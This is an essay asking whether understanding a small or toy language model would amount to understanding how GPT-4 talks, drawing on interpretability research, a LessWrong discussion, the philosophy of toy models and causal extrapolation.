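# Whether Understanding a Small Talking Model Amounts to Understanding GPT-4

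## The question and the background it needs

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2023. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and by making one prediction after another it can write an essay, answer a question or hold a conversation. Engineers know how to build such a network, but they mostly cannot explain how the finished network produces its text. Interpretability research tries to find out. Much of this research studies small models because large ones are so hard to analyze, so it matters a great deal whether an explanation of a small talking model would also explain GPT-4.

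Lucius Bushnaq described the underlying problem in a short note on the discussion forum LessWrong. Bushnaq is a physicist by training who went to work on interpretability at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and he co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues. He writes that he does not understand how GPT-4 can talk, in the same way that a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar has no idea how any such machine could work, so he needs an explanation of the combustion engine rather than a drawing of every plate and cable. Bushnaq wants the equivalent for language models, which would be a sketch of Python code that can talk and that he could write himself, without using a numerical optimiser.

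He was writing against two preoccupations of his own field, which seemed premature to him while nobody had the engine. One is "enumerative safety", the project of describing every part of a network to check that each part looks safe. The other is the trade-off between an explanation's completeness and precision and its length.

The condition about the optimiser matters a great deal, because writing a program that produces a talking model is easy. Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, published a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that trains and runs a GPT, the family of networks to which GPT-4 belongs. He says the file contains the full algorithm and everything else is efficiency. The resulting model can only invent names, but his larger project, nanochat, produces one that can hold a conversation. It has about 8,000 lines of code, and the programmer Simon Willison reported in *nanochat*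 that training takes four hours and $100 of rented computing. None of this would help Bushnaq, because Karpathy's code specifies how to adjust numbers, and the talking comes from the adjusted numbers, which nobody wrote. David Bau, who researches interpretability, made the same distinction in an interview with Persuasion. He said that training strengthens a network's connections when it gets answers right and weakens them when it gets answers wrong, billions of times over, but that how the network then does the task internally is a mystery.

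### Three replies

One commenter agreed with the spirit of the note but proposed a weaker standard. The commenter wrote that it might be enough to understand the principles by which GPT-4 talks, even without being able to build a talking machine from scratch. If the standard had to include building one, a machine that talks in a toy or synthetic language might do. GPT-4's full ability seemed to the commenter too structured for anyone to construct from first principles, though nobody can be sure of that until people understand more.

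Another commenter doubted that language models have any key internal mechanism comparable to an engine, or that a sketch of code would explain much about them. The commenter guessed that something close to what Bushnaq described could be found but would disappoint, while something tremendously complex might be illuminating to a person who managed to understand all of it. This guess is coherent, and the Corolla comparison doesn't rule it out, because people designed the Corolla around an engine, but nobody designed the inside of GPT-4.

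Another reply raised a practical side of the same worry. Much interpretability research works from the bottom up. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* defines this work as matching low-level components to pieces of an algorithm that humans can follow, and building an overall picture from there. A researcher who works this way may have to explain arbitrary parts of GPT-4 very accurately before being able to say how it talks.

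A third commenter wanted the request in measurable terms, and asked how much performance the hand-written program could lose, how wide a range of GPT-4's abilities it had to cover, and how many lines it could take. The commenter also asked whether a rough theoretical account would count, and offered the one in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The paper splits the error of an ideal predictor into a part that comes from not yet knowing what a family of tasks has in common and a part that comes from not yet knowing the particular task. The commenter suspected that Bushnaq would reject this account because no code follows from it. The commenter thought a comprehensible and reasonably short sketch of GPT-4 was about as likely as one of a clever person's brain, and pointed out that GPT-4 knows far more than any person.

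That last comparison does not quite apply, because Bushnaq had not asked for all of GPT-4. The demand for a threshold is a stronger objection. A table of which word most often follows each word can generate strings that look a little like English, but nobody believes it reveals how GPT-4 talks. A program must start to count as talking somewhere between the table and GPT-4, and the note does not specify where. Others in the thread pointed to models trained on simple children's stories, or argued that understanding is a matter of how far one can compress an explanation.

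### What is inside a language model

The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) describes microgpt, a model small enough to serve as a worked example. Karpathy trained it on 32,000 first names. Before a network can process text, a program has to split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in most models and single letters in this one. Microgpt has 27 tokens: the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name. Given the letters so far, the network assigns each token a probability of coming next. To write a name, the program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again.

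Loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a text of *N* tokens it is the average

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token),

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A network that spreads its bets evenly over 27 tokens has a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3, and that is where microgpt starts. It ends near 2.37, which corresponds to hesitating among some 11 equally likely letters instead of 27. That is a modest gain, but first names are hard to predict, and the names it makes up are plausible ones.

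Between those two figures lies training. The network computes its probabilities from a fixed set of numbers, its parameters or weights, and these begin as random values. Training takes a name, works out the loss, and then works out for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. This rate of change is the gradient. Each parameter then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

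new weight = old weight − step size × gradient.

The procedure is gradient descent, which is what Bushnaq means by a numerical optimiser. Microgpt's training takes 1,000 such steps, each on one name, and uses a refinement of gradient descent called Adam. No person chooses the value of any parameter.

People choose the architecture, which is a transformer. For each position in the text, the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers (16 in microgpt) that initially encodes the token and its position. The vector then passes through one or more layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP, and each block adds its result to the vector.

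Attention moves information between positions. The block computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The vector at the last letter of an unfinished name can therefore include information about the earlier letters. Microgpt has four attention heads, which do this in parallel with separate queries and keys. The MLP block looks at one position at a time. It expands the 16 numbers to 64, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the rest back into 16. The 64 numbers are the block's neurons. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector into a score for each token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

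All the parameters of microgpt fit in a short table.

| Part | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Codes for the tokens | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Codes for the positions | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Attention block | 4 × 16 × 16 | 1,024 |
| MLP block | 2 × 16 × 64 | 2,048 |
| Scores for the next token | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Total | | 4,192 |

A printout of these 4,192 numbers would not explain why the network scores one letter higher than another, so interpretability researchers look for larger units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a pattern across many neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* mentions a feature for "God" that researchers found in an artificially simple network of 512 neurons. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one identifiable behaviour. A model of names might, for example, have a circuit that prevents the same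 letter from appearing three times in a row. An attention head would fetch the previous letter, a neuron in the MLP block would become active when that letter matched the current one, and that neuron's output weights would lower the score of a further repeat. To test this explanation, a researcher would switch the neuron off and see whether triple letters appear. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the general aim as reverse engineering what networks have learned into algorithms and concepts that humans can understand, in enough detail to show cause and effect.

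### GPT-4 as the example

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer, first trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data and then trained with human feedback to steer its answers. The report includes test scores, such as results on a simulated bar exam that placed GPT-4 in about the top tenth of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in about the bottom tenth. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation and the make-up of the data. It has not published the weights either. Outsiders can query GPT-4 but cannot inspect its internals, so they have mostly inferred what they believe about them from other models.

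According to the report, GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the round of human feedback. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities come mainly from the first stage of training, next-token prediction. An explanation of how GPT-4 passes a bar exam therefore has to account mostly for what the model learned in that stage.

Meta's Llama 3 gives an idea of the scale. Willison, passing on Karpathy's April 2024 review of it, listed versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Willison thought a 400-billion-parameter version, not yet released, might be the first openly licensed model in GPT-4's class. The 70-billion-parameter version has about 17 million times as many parameters as microgpt.

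GPT-4 stands here for production models, the large language models that companies deploy to the public. Newer models are much more capable, and the same question applies to them. Longreads' *What Is Claude?* (2026), which introduces a long report on Anthropic, describes the company as betting heavily on interpretability to find out what is going on in its own model, Claude.

### The argument in five premises

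The proposal to settle for a toy language involves several kinds of systems. A toy model is deliberately simplified to isolate a single mechanism. A small model is trained in the same way as a large one, but with far fewer parameters or on simpler text; microgpt is an extreme case. A synthetic language has rules that its designer wrote down in full. A hand-built machine has no training, because a person wrote or set every part of it.

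Nobody in the thread spelled out how one gets from a toy talker to GPT-4. The route seems to need five premises:

1. Being able to write a machine of some kind shows that one understands how that kind of machine works.
2. A machine that speaks a toy language talks, in the relevant sense.
3. People can explain such a machine completely.
4. Large models work by the same mechanisms.
5. What large models add is more content and no new principles.

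If all five hold, then whoever can build and explain the toy machine understands how GPT-4 talks.

"Principle" here means how a machine is able to talk at all, and "content" means the particular facts and rules it has stored. Bushnaq's question is about principle. Someone who knew the answer would still not know what GPT-4 has stored about French tax law, or where, just as someone can understand combustion without knowing what is under a Corolla's dashboard.

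The premises are hard to satisfy together. If a person writes the toy machine by hand, its explanation is complete from the start, since the author knows what every line is for. But nothing guarantees that gradient descent arrives at the same design, so the claim that large models work the same way has little support. If the machine is instead a small trained model, its similarity to GPT-4 is much easier to believe. But nobody wrote its weights, so a complete explanation requires research, and being able to produce the machine no longer shows any understanding of it.

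It is also possible for large models to keep every mechanism of the small ones and to have others besides, in which case the fourth premise would be true and the fifth false. OpenAI's report contains a result that may seem to speak for both. Its engineers fitted a curve,

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

to the final losses *L* of smaller models, where *C* is the computation spent on training, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. So at least one important quantity runs smoothly from small to large. Loss is an average over a great many predictions, though, and networks with quite different insides could arrive at the same average. The experience of people who looked inside has been less smooth. According to Astral Codex Ten, early success on the artificially simple network raised hopes that the method would scale up,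 and by 2024–2025 the clarity had gone and researchers were confused again.

The commenter who doubted that there are any key gears has a more basic objection, which is that the fifth premise depends on being able to tell principles from content. A car's engine is distinct from the rest of the car, but GPT-4 would have no such division if it talked by using an enormous number of special-case rules, each useful in a few situations and none more central than the rest. Understanding a toy machine that uses a few hundred rules for its small language would then explain only those rules, and each of the millions in GPT-4 would need its own explanation.

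## Whether being able to build a thing shows that you understand it

The first of the five premises is that anyone who can write a machine of some kind understands how that kind of machine works. This is plausible for a bicycle but false for a child, since parents can produce a child without knowing how a brain works. Whether it holds for talking machines depends on what there is to understand about them and what counts as writing one.

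### Four things a person can understand

Someone who claims to understand a talking machine could mean that they know any of four things. The first is the recipe that produces it, which consists of the architecture, the training procedure and the data. The second is the principle, which is how any machine could talk at all. The third is the mechanism by which this particular machine talks. The fourth is its content, the facts and rules it has stored. People often know one of these without knowing the others.

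Karpathy knows how to build microgpt, his tiny generator of names. He can predict roughly how low its loss will go, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. He can also change what it generates by changing its training data, so that a network trained on a list of towns will invent towns. And he can tell that microgpt will never print a digit, because it has no token for one, and that it cannot use more than 16 positions of text, because it has codes for only 16.

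Knowing the training recipe can even give a person some control over the inside of a network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports experiments on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Networks that learn it sometimes "grok", which means they fit the training examples almost perfectly while failing on new ones, then much later abruptly start getting the new ones right. The researchers varied the learning rule and found that it affected whether a network grokked at all. It also affected whether the same periodic computation occupied a small group of neurons or nearly all of them, which made a difference to how robust and adaptable the networks were. But the researchers had to examine the inside of the networks to find this out, so they needed some knowledge of mechanism to learn what the recipe was doing.

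Bushnaq says he lacks the principle. Someone who has it can design a new machine that works the same way, and can reject some designs before anyone builds them. For example, Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of heat engines implies that no engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of its heat into work, where the temperatures are in kelvin. An engineer can use this limit to reject a proposed engine without seeing the drawings, but not to find out why a particular engine is knocking.

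Understanding a model requires knowing its mechanism, which is what most interpretability research looks for. Someone who knows how a model works can predict what it will do with untried inputs, including where it will fail, and can change one behaviour by altering the part responsible. They can also rule out rival explanations of a success, such as that the model passed an exam by memorising the questions.

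Content is the easiest of the four to sample from outside, because one can ask the model questions. Somebody who questioned GPT-4 about French tax law for a month could predict many of its answers without knowing how it produces them. Correcting a stored error at its source is harder, because one has to know where the error is. Showing that a model hasn't stored something is harder still. A model that fails to answer a question about poisons may still have stored information about them, which is why enumerative safety aims at a full inventory.

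For premise 1 to help Bushnaq, building has to be evidence that the builder has the principle, and not just the recipe.

### Feynman's blackboard and Yudkowsky's essays

People who treat building as the test of understanding usually quote the physicist Richard Feynman. A photograph in the Caltech Archives, *Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death* (1988), shows the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand." McGill Library's *Know how to solve every problem that has been solved* takes its title from another line on the board. Together, the two lines suggest that by "create" Feynman meant working a result out for himself rather than getting a device to run.

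Feynman's sentence also doesn't establish the premise. If he cannot create something, he does not understand it, which means that he can create whatever he understands. The premise requires the converse, that people understand whatever they can create. One can accept Feynman's sentence and still think that people constantly create things they don't understand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, comes closer to giving an argument. In *Truly Part Of You* (2007), he recommends asking how you would regenerate any piece of knowledge if it vanished from your mind. His example is a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep comes back. An apprentice who has only learned the motions will manage until an extra pebble falls in by accident. He won't know how to correct the count, because he doesn't know that the pebbles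 should match the sheep still outside. The shepherd knows this, so he can repair the system and could also improve it.

The test gets harder as more knowledge is deleted. Yudkowsky thinks he could re-prove the Pythagorean theorem if he lost every proof of it, but he is less sure he would notice there was a theorem to prove if he lost the theorem too.

Some neuroscientists apply a similar standard to the brain. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *The litmus test for whether we have actually understood the brain*, Michele Basso of UCLA says that understanding a thing means being able to explain it, make predictions from the explanation, and get it working again after taking it apart or breaking it. Repair is a harder test than construction in one respect, because nobody can fix an arbitrary fault just by following the assembly instructions.

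Tests of this kind are awkward to apply to language. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that foreign languages are so hard to learn because you can't derive the word for "desk", and an English–Spanish dictionary has no description much simpler than a huge lookup table. So a person might know perfectly well how a machine could talk and still be unable to rebuild one from memory, since much of the information it needs can't be derived from any principle.

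A day earlier, Yudkowsky had published *Artificial Addition*, a parable about people who can add but don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators hold a table of sums for numbers up to one hundred, which experts typed in, and give an error for two hundred plus two hundred. To fix this, some want to store more facts or have the calculator learn arithmetic by reading the Web. Others want to imitate evolution or wait for faster hardware, and one suggests neural networks, since you can train them to do things "without knowing how they do them". Yudkowsky thinks they are all dodging the real problem, which is that they don't know what addition is, and he writes that clever ways around that ignorance never work.

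This failed as a forecast about AI. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) points out that learning from a huge body of internet text is how language models came about. Its author blames the analogy, because language is part of intelligence but not of arithmetic, so a route from language to intelligence makes more sense than one from language to addition. The author also suspects that Yudkowsky expected intelligence to have a simple core, but concedes that it may still turn out to have one.

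The failed forecast weakens premise 1. Yudkowsky was wrong that nobody could build the machine without the missing insight, so GPT-4's existence doesn't prove that somebody had that insight.

### Why the optimiser matters

Microgpt clearly shows that someone can build a model without knowing everything about how it works once trained. Karpathy released it on 12 February 2026, and Julio notes in *Demystifying AI* that it imports only three of Python's standard modules. Karpathy even wrote out the calculation of gradients, which programmers normally leave to a large library. He calls the file an art project and says he cannot simplify it any further. He knows every step of the recipe, but he could not learn from the code which of the 4,192 trained numbers make the model likely to end a name in "a". To find out, he would have to investigate the network like anyone else.

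Someone can write the complete program without knowing how to predict the next letter well. Gradient descent only needs a way to measure how good a prediction is, and the list of names supplies the right answers.

In a literal sense, Karpathy passes Yudkowsky's test. If he lost the trained numbers, he could run the script again from the same random start and get the same 4,192 numbers back. But the optimiser, not Karpathy, would regenerate them. If someone secretly altered fifty of the numbers, he would be like the apprentice with the extra pebble. He could retrain the network from scratch, but he could not work out from his own understanding what those fifty numbers should have been.

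Bushnaq's condition is a rough one all the same. Consider a table that gives, for each letter *a*, the probability that letter *b* comes next:

p(b after a) = (times *b* follows *a*) / (times anything follows *a*).

Nobody chooses the numbers in this table either. They come from counting, and the resulting table has the lowest possible loss, among all tables of this form, on the names it was made from. Counting is therefore a way of optimising numerically, and a strict reading of Bushnaq's condition would forbid it. That seems wrong, because anybody can state what each entry means and why it has that value. He needs to exclude only the numbers whose function nobody can state. People who set every weight of a network themselves, as researchers at the Alignment Research Center have done with some very small networks, satisfy the condition on either reading.

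### Whether the recipe is explanation enough

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording defended something close to the opposite view in 2019. They observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They argued that such networks are much easier to understand through the code that produces them than through the resulting connections, and conjectured that the same is true of brains. Lindsay's *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes, without fully accepting, a stronger view that one should specify only the architecture, the objective and the learning algorithm, because the particular computations emerge from those three. On that view, Karpathy's 200 lines and his list of names are already the compact explanation of microgpt, and what Bushnaq is asking for may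 not exist.

There is good evidence that studying how networks learn can explain things that the finished weights cannot. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, discuss networks simplified until their learning becomes solvable on paper. One such network learns which properties belong to which living things. It picks up broad distinctions, such as animal against plant, before finer ones, such as rose against daisy, and it does so in fairly sudden stages, much as children do. Saxe had earlier worked out the mathematics with James McClelland and Surya Ganguli. If a distinction has strength *s* in the data, the network's own version of it grows from a small starting value *a₀* along the curve

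a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where *τ* sets the pace of learning. The curve stays nearly flat, then rises steeply and levels off at *s*. It reaches the halfway point at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With *a₀* = 0.001, a distinction of strength 3 reaches that point at 1.3*τ*, well before one of strength 1, which reaches it at 3.5*τ*. Shallow versions of the network reach the same final state without going through the stages, so examining only the finished networks would not reveal the difference.

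That is a real success for the approach, but it took a derivation, and having the code would not have been enough. Saxe and colleagues complain that specifying an architecture, a learning rule and a cost function gives neuroscientists "only the scantiest roadmap", because nobody has general principles for choosing among designs. Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a direct reply to Lillicrap and Kording, set a much higher standard. They would say that we understand neural networks only when someone who is told that the best model for a task has 100 layers can correct the number to 101. By that standard, even Karpathy does not understand his own recipe. The standard is surely too high, since engineers understand bridges without knowing the best number of rivets, but Ierusalem and Senin are right that someone can have a recipe and still need to run it to find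 out what it produces.

Lindsay replies differently, arguing that shorter descriptions of trained networks probably exist. In one study she cites, researchers could predict as many as 95% of a model's weights from the remaining 5%, and others have trained networks with a fraction of the weights that perform as well as dense ones. When she was writing, the main thing anyone knew about good weights was that optimisation can find them, and she thinks one could hope to know more.

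Lindsay also notices that the recipe is not very compact once you include the data, which is a serious difficulty for language models. The larger of the two Llama 3 models that Willison listed had over 200 tokens of training text for every parameter, so the full recipe is far longer than the model. The same amount of other text of the same sort may well have produced a similar model. But then the explanation has to include what it is about text of that sort that makes a network talk, and Karpathy's code doesn't include that. The same 200 lines would train a network to produce melodies or chess openings if someone wrote those out as strings of letters.

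Knowing a network's weights as well as its training recipe doesn't show that you understand it either. In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) treat it as an open question what it would mean to understand how artificial networks compute, even when researchers know every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history.

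Recent work mostly treats recipe and mechanism as parts of one subject. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that most interpretability research still examines a trained model as a fixed object. Some developers now publish copies of a model saved at many points during training, as with the Pythia models, so researchers can watch a mechanism form, change or disappear. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the mathematical study of training "learning mechanics" and proposes that it should explain why the mechanisms that interpretability researchers find arise. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues for starting with the data, whose patterns shape the network's internal structure through training. Lillicrap and Kording may well be right that the recipe is the easiest thing to understand about a network. That still doesn't answer Bushnaq, who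 could have learned the recipe by reading 200 lines.

### Machines that talk by other means

Banning the optimiser is not enough to make the premise hold, because people have written talking programs by hand since the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA in 1966. The program looks for keywords in what the user types, cuts the sentence up around them, and fits the pieces into a prepared reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it finds "you" and "me", keeps the word between them, and asks what makes the user think it hates them. When it finds no keyword, it gives a stock reply such as "Please go on." When ELIZA used a script that imitated a psychotherapist, some people confided in it.

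Weizenbaum wrote every rule in ELIZA and knew what each was for, so he completely understood its recipe, mechanism and content. He had certainly found a way for a machine to keep up one side of a conversation, but his method relied on the user to supply all the substance and would be useless for writing an essay or passing a bar exam. A few years later, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU could hold a real discussion about toy blocks on a tabletop, but about nothing else.

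Word-pair generators, or Markov generators, are closer to language models because they also produce text by choosing one likely word after another. Claude Shannon made one in 1948 without a computer. He picked a word from a book, opened the book somewhere else, read on until he found the same word, wrote down the word after it, and repeated this with the new word. The resulting text, which includes the phrase "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer", makes no sense as a whole, although each word plausibly follows the one before it.

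Longer contexts don't fix this, because the tables quickly become impossible to fill. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a table of pairs needs about 16 billion entries, and a table of triples about 2 quadrillion. The table of triples would have 140 times as many entries as there are tokens in Llama 3's training text, so nearly all of them would be empty, and three tokens is still shorter than most sentences. A model that can continue a paragraph nobody has written before must be doing something other than looking up which token came next in its training text. People who can build the table understand it completely, but that teaches them very little about how such a model works.

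A large difference in mechanism does not always show up in the loss. In a lecture for makemore, one of the projects that led up to microgpt, Karpathy built a table of 729 letter-pair counts from the same list of names and got a loss of about 2.45. Microgpt, which has attention, an MLP block and nearly six times as many numbers as the table, ends near 2.37. On a task this easy, a model that uses only the last letter does almost as well as a transformer. A hand-written talking program is therefore evidence about the principle behind GPT-4 only if it does something that pair tables and keyword tricks cannot, and anyone who proposes such a program should say in advance what that is.

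### Understanding an engine without machining one

Feynman's claim has exceptions too, because people can understand a thing without being able to build it. Carnot is remembered for his theory of engines rather than for building one. Many people know that fuel burns in a cylinder, that the hot gas expands and pushes a piston, and that a crank turns the push into rotation. They can predict that the engine will stop if you block its air supply, and that a leaky piston will reduce its power. Hardly any of them could machine a cylinder, but it would be odd to say that they therefore don't understand engines.

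A lack of materials or tools is less of an excuse for failing to write a program than for failing to build a physical machine. A person who can explain how a machine could talk, but cannot write even a rough program based on that explanation, probably has a gap in the explanation. Trying to write the program is a good way to find the gap, because a computer will not fill in a step that the programmer skipped.

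Programming does require content. A program that talks in English needs tens of thousands of words and some idea of how people use each of them, so somebody who understood the principle might still give up long before the program produced anything sensible. The suggested toy language helps because its designer can keep the vocabulary to a few dozen words and write down all the rules. A person who still cannot write the program can then no longer attribute the failure to the size of the vocabulary.

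## How a toy model can explain something larger

Somebody who has written a program that talks in a language of a few dozen words may understand every line of it, but GPT-4 is a different machine. Scientists in other fields also study one system to learn about another. For example, they explain a planet's orbit with a model of only two bodies, or feed a mould toxin to rats to learn about cancer in people. Philosophers of science have studied when such inferences are justified.

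### Explaining how something could happen

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) defines a toy model as an extremely simple and strongly idealised model of a phenomenon. Such models are puzzling because they are false, yet most accounts of explanation require an explanation to be at least roughly true. The paper addresses this by distinguishing how-actually explanations, which give the factors that bring the phenomenon about, from how-possibly explanations, which give factors that could bring it about but leave open whether they do.

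Their main example of the latter is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Agents of two colours start at random places on a grid, and an agent moves to an empty spot if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the grid separates into areas of one colour, although every agent would have been content in a minority. So segregation doesn't require strongly racist attitudes. But Schelling did not show that Chicago became segregated in this way. His agents have no incomes, they can always move, and they start from a random mixture that no real city ever had.

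A model of the Sun and one planet omits just as much, yet it explains the Earth's actual orbit. The difference is that we can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and calculate how much each changes the result. Reutlinger and colleagues call such a model "embedded" in a well-confirmed theory and Schelling's "autonomous". They argue that an embedded model gives a how-actually explanation if the theory justifies its simplifications, whereas some autonomous models, including Schelling's, are best read as how-possibly explanations.

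A toy talking machine would be autonomous for now, because nobody has a theory for calculating how its workings would have to change if its vocabulary grew from 40 words to 100,000. "Learning mechanics" might become such a theory, but so far it is mostly a proposal. Without further evidence, the toy machine would explain only how a machine could talk.

That would already be worth having. Bushnaq's 17th-century scholar cannot imagine how any vehicle moves without an animal to pull it, and even a crude steam cart would cure him of that. How-possibly explanations can also be a first step towards better ones. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of incomes in which two agents meet, pool their money and divide it at random:

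new money of agent 1 = ε(m₁ + m₂), new money of agent 2 = (1 − ε)(m₁ + m₂),

where *m₁* and *m₂* are what they had before and *ε* is a random number between 0 and 1. This absurd economy reproduces some broad features of real income distributions. Other researchers then let the agents save part of their money, and the new model fitted the data better. Somebody might improve a toy talker in the same way, though only up to a point. A sociological model of unemployment in Stockholm, with 87,924 agents based on demographic records, is far more realistic than Schelling's grid, but Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp it. A toy talker that grew until it matched GPT-4 would probably have the same defect.

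Schelling's grid produces segregation, which is what he wanted to explain, but a machine that speaks a toy language doesn't produce anything like GPT-4's talk. Even a how-possibly explanation of GPT-4 therefore needs a reason to believe that the toy's method would keep working as the language grew. If a program needed twice as many rules for every ten words added, the number of rules would double 996 times as its vocabulary grew from 40 words to 10,000. The program would explain how a machine can talk in 40 words, but the growth in rules would be good evidence that GPT-4 uses a different method.

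### When the missing details do not matter

One way to show that a toy model explains how a larger system actually works, and not just how it might work, is to show that the details it omits make no difference. Batterman and Rice (2014) build their account on this idea in *Minimal Model Explanations*. They argue that a toy model explains a real system because we can explain why a whole class of systems behaves alike on a large scale despite their differences in detail, not because the model and the system have features in common.

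Their best-known example is a lattice gas, in which imaginary particles hop along the lines of a grid and bounce off one another by a few simple rules. Water molecules do nothing of the kind. But average over enough of the particles as they flow between two plates, and the speed follows the same curve as it does for water:

u(y) = (G/2μ) · y(h − y).

Here *u* is the speed at a distance *y* from one plate, *h* is the gap between the plates, *G* is the drop in pressure per unit length, and *μ* is the viscosity. The flow is fastest in the middle and stops at the plates. The properties of the molecules affect this curve only through *μ*. Physicists can show why the other molecular details don't matter with a method called the renormalization group, in which they average over larger and larger blocks of a system and track which differences between systems remain.

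Batterman and Rice think an explanation of this sort has to answer three questions: why the omitted details are irrelevant, why the remaining features are necessary, and why such different systems share those features. Their critics doubt that this is a new kind of explanation. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, argues that the account may reduce to the view it rejects, that a model explains by sharing features with its target. He also argues that it cannot explain why people use the lattice gas to explain water and never the reverse. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) adds that the renormalization group cannot answer the three questions by itself. Despite these objections, anyone who omits a detail still needs a reason to think it doesn't matter, because a toy and its target can share a feature that has nothing to do with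 the behaviour in question.

Whether a detail matters depends on the behaviour being explained. Many details seem not to matter for a language model's average loss, since OpenAI could predict GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. The curve it used is perhaps the closest thing in the field to the curve for water, but OpenAI fitted it to measurements, and nobody has derived it the way physicists derive the flow between two plates.

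Talking is harder to explain with a toy model. One could add the missing details back one at a time, first more words, then longer sentences, then more topics, and check after each change whether the explanation still predicts what the model does. If it did, that would be decent evidence that the explanation holds within the range tested. Some omissions will certainly matter, though. For example, if every word in the toy language has exactly one meaning, the model needs nothing like whatever GPT-4 uses to tell a river bank from a bank that lends money.

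### The extrapolator's circle

Examining the target system to see whether an explanation carries over can make the toy model unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes a case in which *X* causes *Z* and *Z* causes *Y* in one population, and we want to know whether *X* causes *Y* in a second. We could check that the second population has the same two links, but that would answer the question without the first population. Similarly, somebody who could verify that GPT-4 works like the small model would apparently already know how GPT-4 works.

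If researchers assume that results carry over until they learn of a reason why not, extrapolation becomes easiest to justify when they know least about either system, because they won't have noticed any differences. Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist who came to Steel's book from research on language models, points out this flaw in his review, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

Steel's solution is to compare the two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. He illustrates this with aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins also get more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes it too, and an experiment on humans would have been unethical. So researchers compared how the three species process the poison. An early phase of metabolism was similar in all three,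 but in a later phase only mice detoxified the poison very effectively. What remained then bound to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, which the researchers found in living rats and in human cells in a dish. They could conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in any person.

Steel also recommends checking late in the process, at a bottleneck. If the poison can affect cancer only through one stage, any earlier difference that blocks the effect will be visible at that stage, so researchers don't need to examine the earlier steps separately.

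The circuit imagined earlier for microgpt, which prevents triple letters, can be used to try this on language models. A researcher could test whether Llama 3 does the same without having to explain all of Llama 3, by first checking the stage where the two models are most likely to differ. That is the first stage, where an attention head fetches the previous letter. Microgpt's tokens are letters, but many of Llama 3's are whole words, so often there is no separate position from which a head could fetch the previous letter. Llama 3 must get its spelling from somewhere else, so the explanation fails at this stage. An explanation of how a model copies a name from earlier in a text would be more likely to apply to both models, because both can look back at earlier tokens.

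This is much easier than toxicology in one respect, because anyone who has a large model's weights can record every number it computes or switch off any part of it. Researchers are short of time and ideas instead, and Steel's method reduces the need for both. Outsiders can't use it on GPT-4 because OpenAI hasn't released the weights, so they would have to test a different large model and then extrapolate again from that model to GPT-4.

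The method also doesn't help with a model that doesn't exist yet. Khosrowi distinguishes attributing an effect that has already been observed, as with aflatoxin, from predicting the effect of something nobody has tried. His example is giving out free bed nets to prevent malaria, which works only if people hang the nets over their beds. In some places they might fish with them instead, and where nobody has handed out nets, there are no data on how people use them. Khosrowi suggests asking people what they would do, but an AI company that wants to predict how its next model will work can't question a network it hasn't trained.

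Russo (2009) raises a more troubling objection in *Comparative process tracing*, a largely favourable review of Steel's book. She notes that Steel's argument justifies concluding that the cause has its effect in the target too, but doesn't establish the target's mechanism, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results. A toxicologist may not mind if the poison takes a slightly different route to the same effect, but Bushnaq would mind a great deal, because he wants to know the route. For his purposes, researchers would have to compare every stage at which two designs could diverge while giving the same output, not just the bottleneck.

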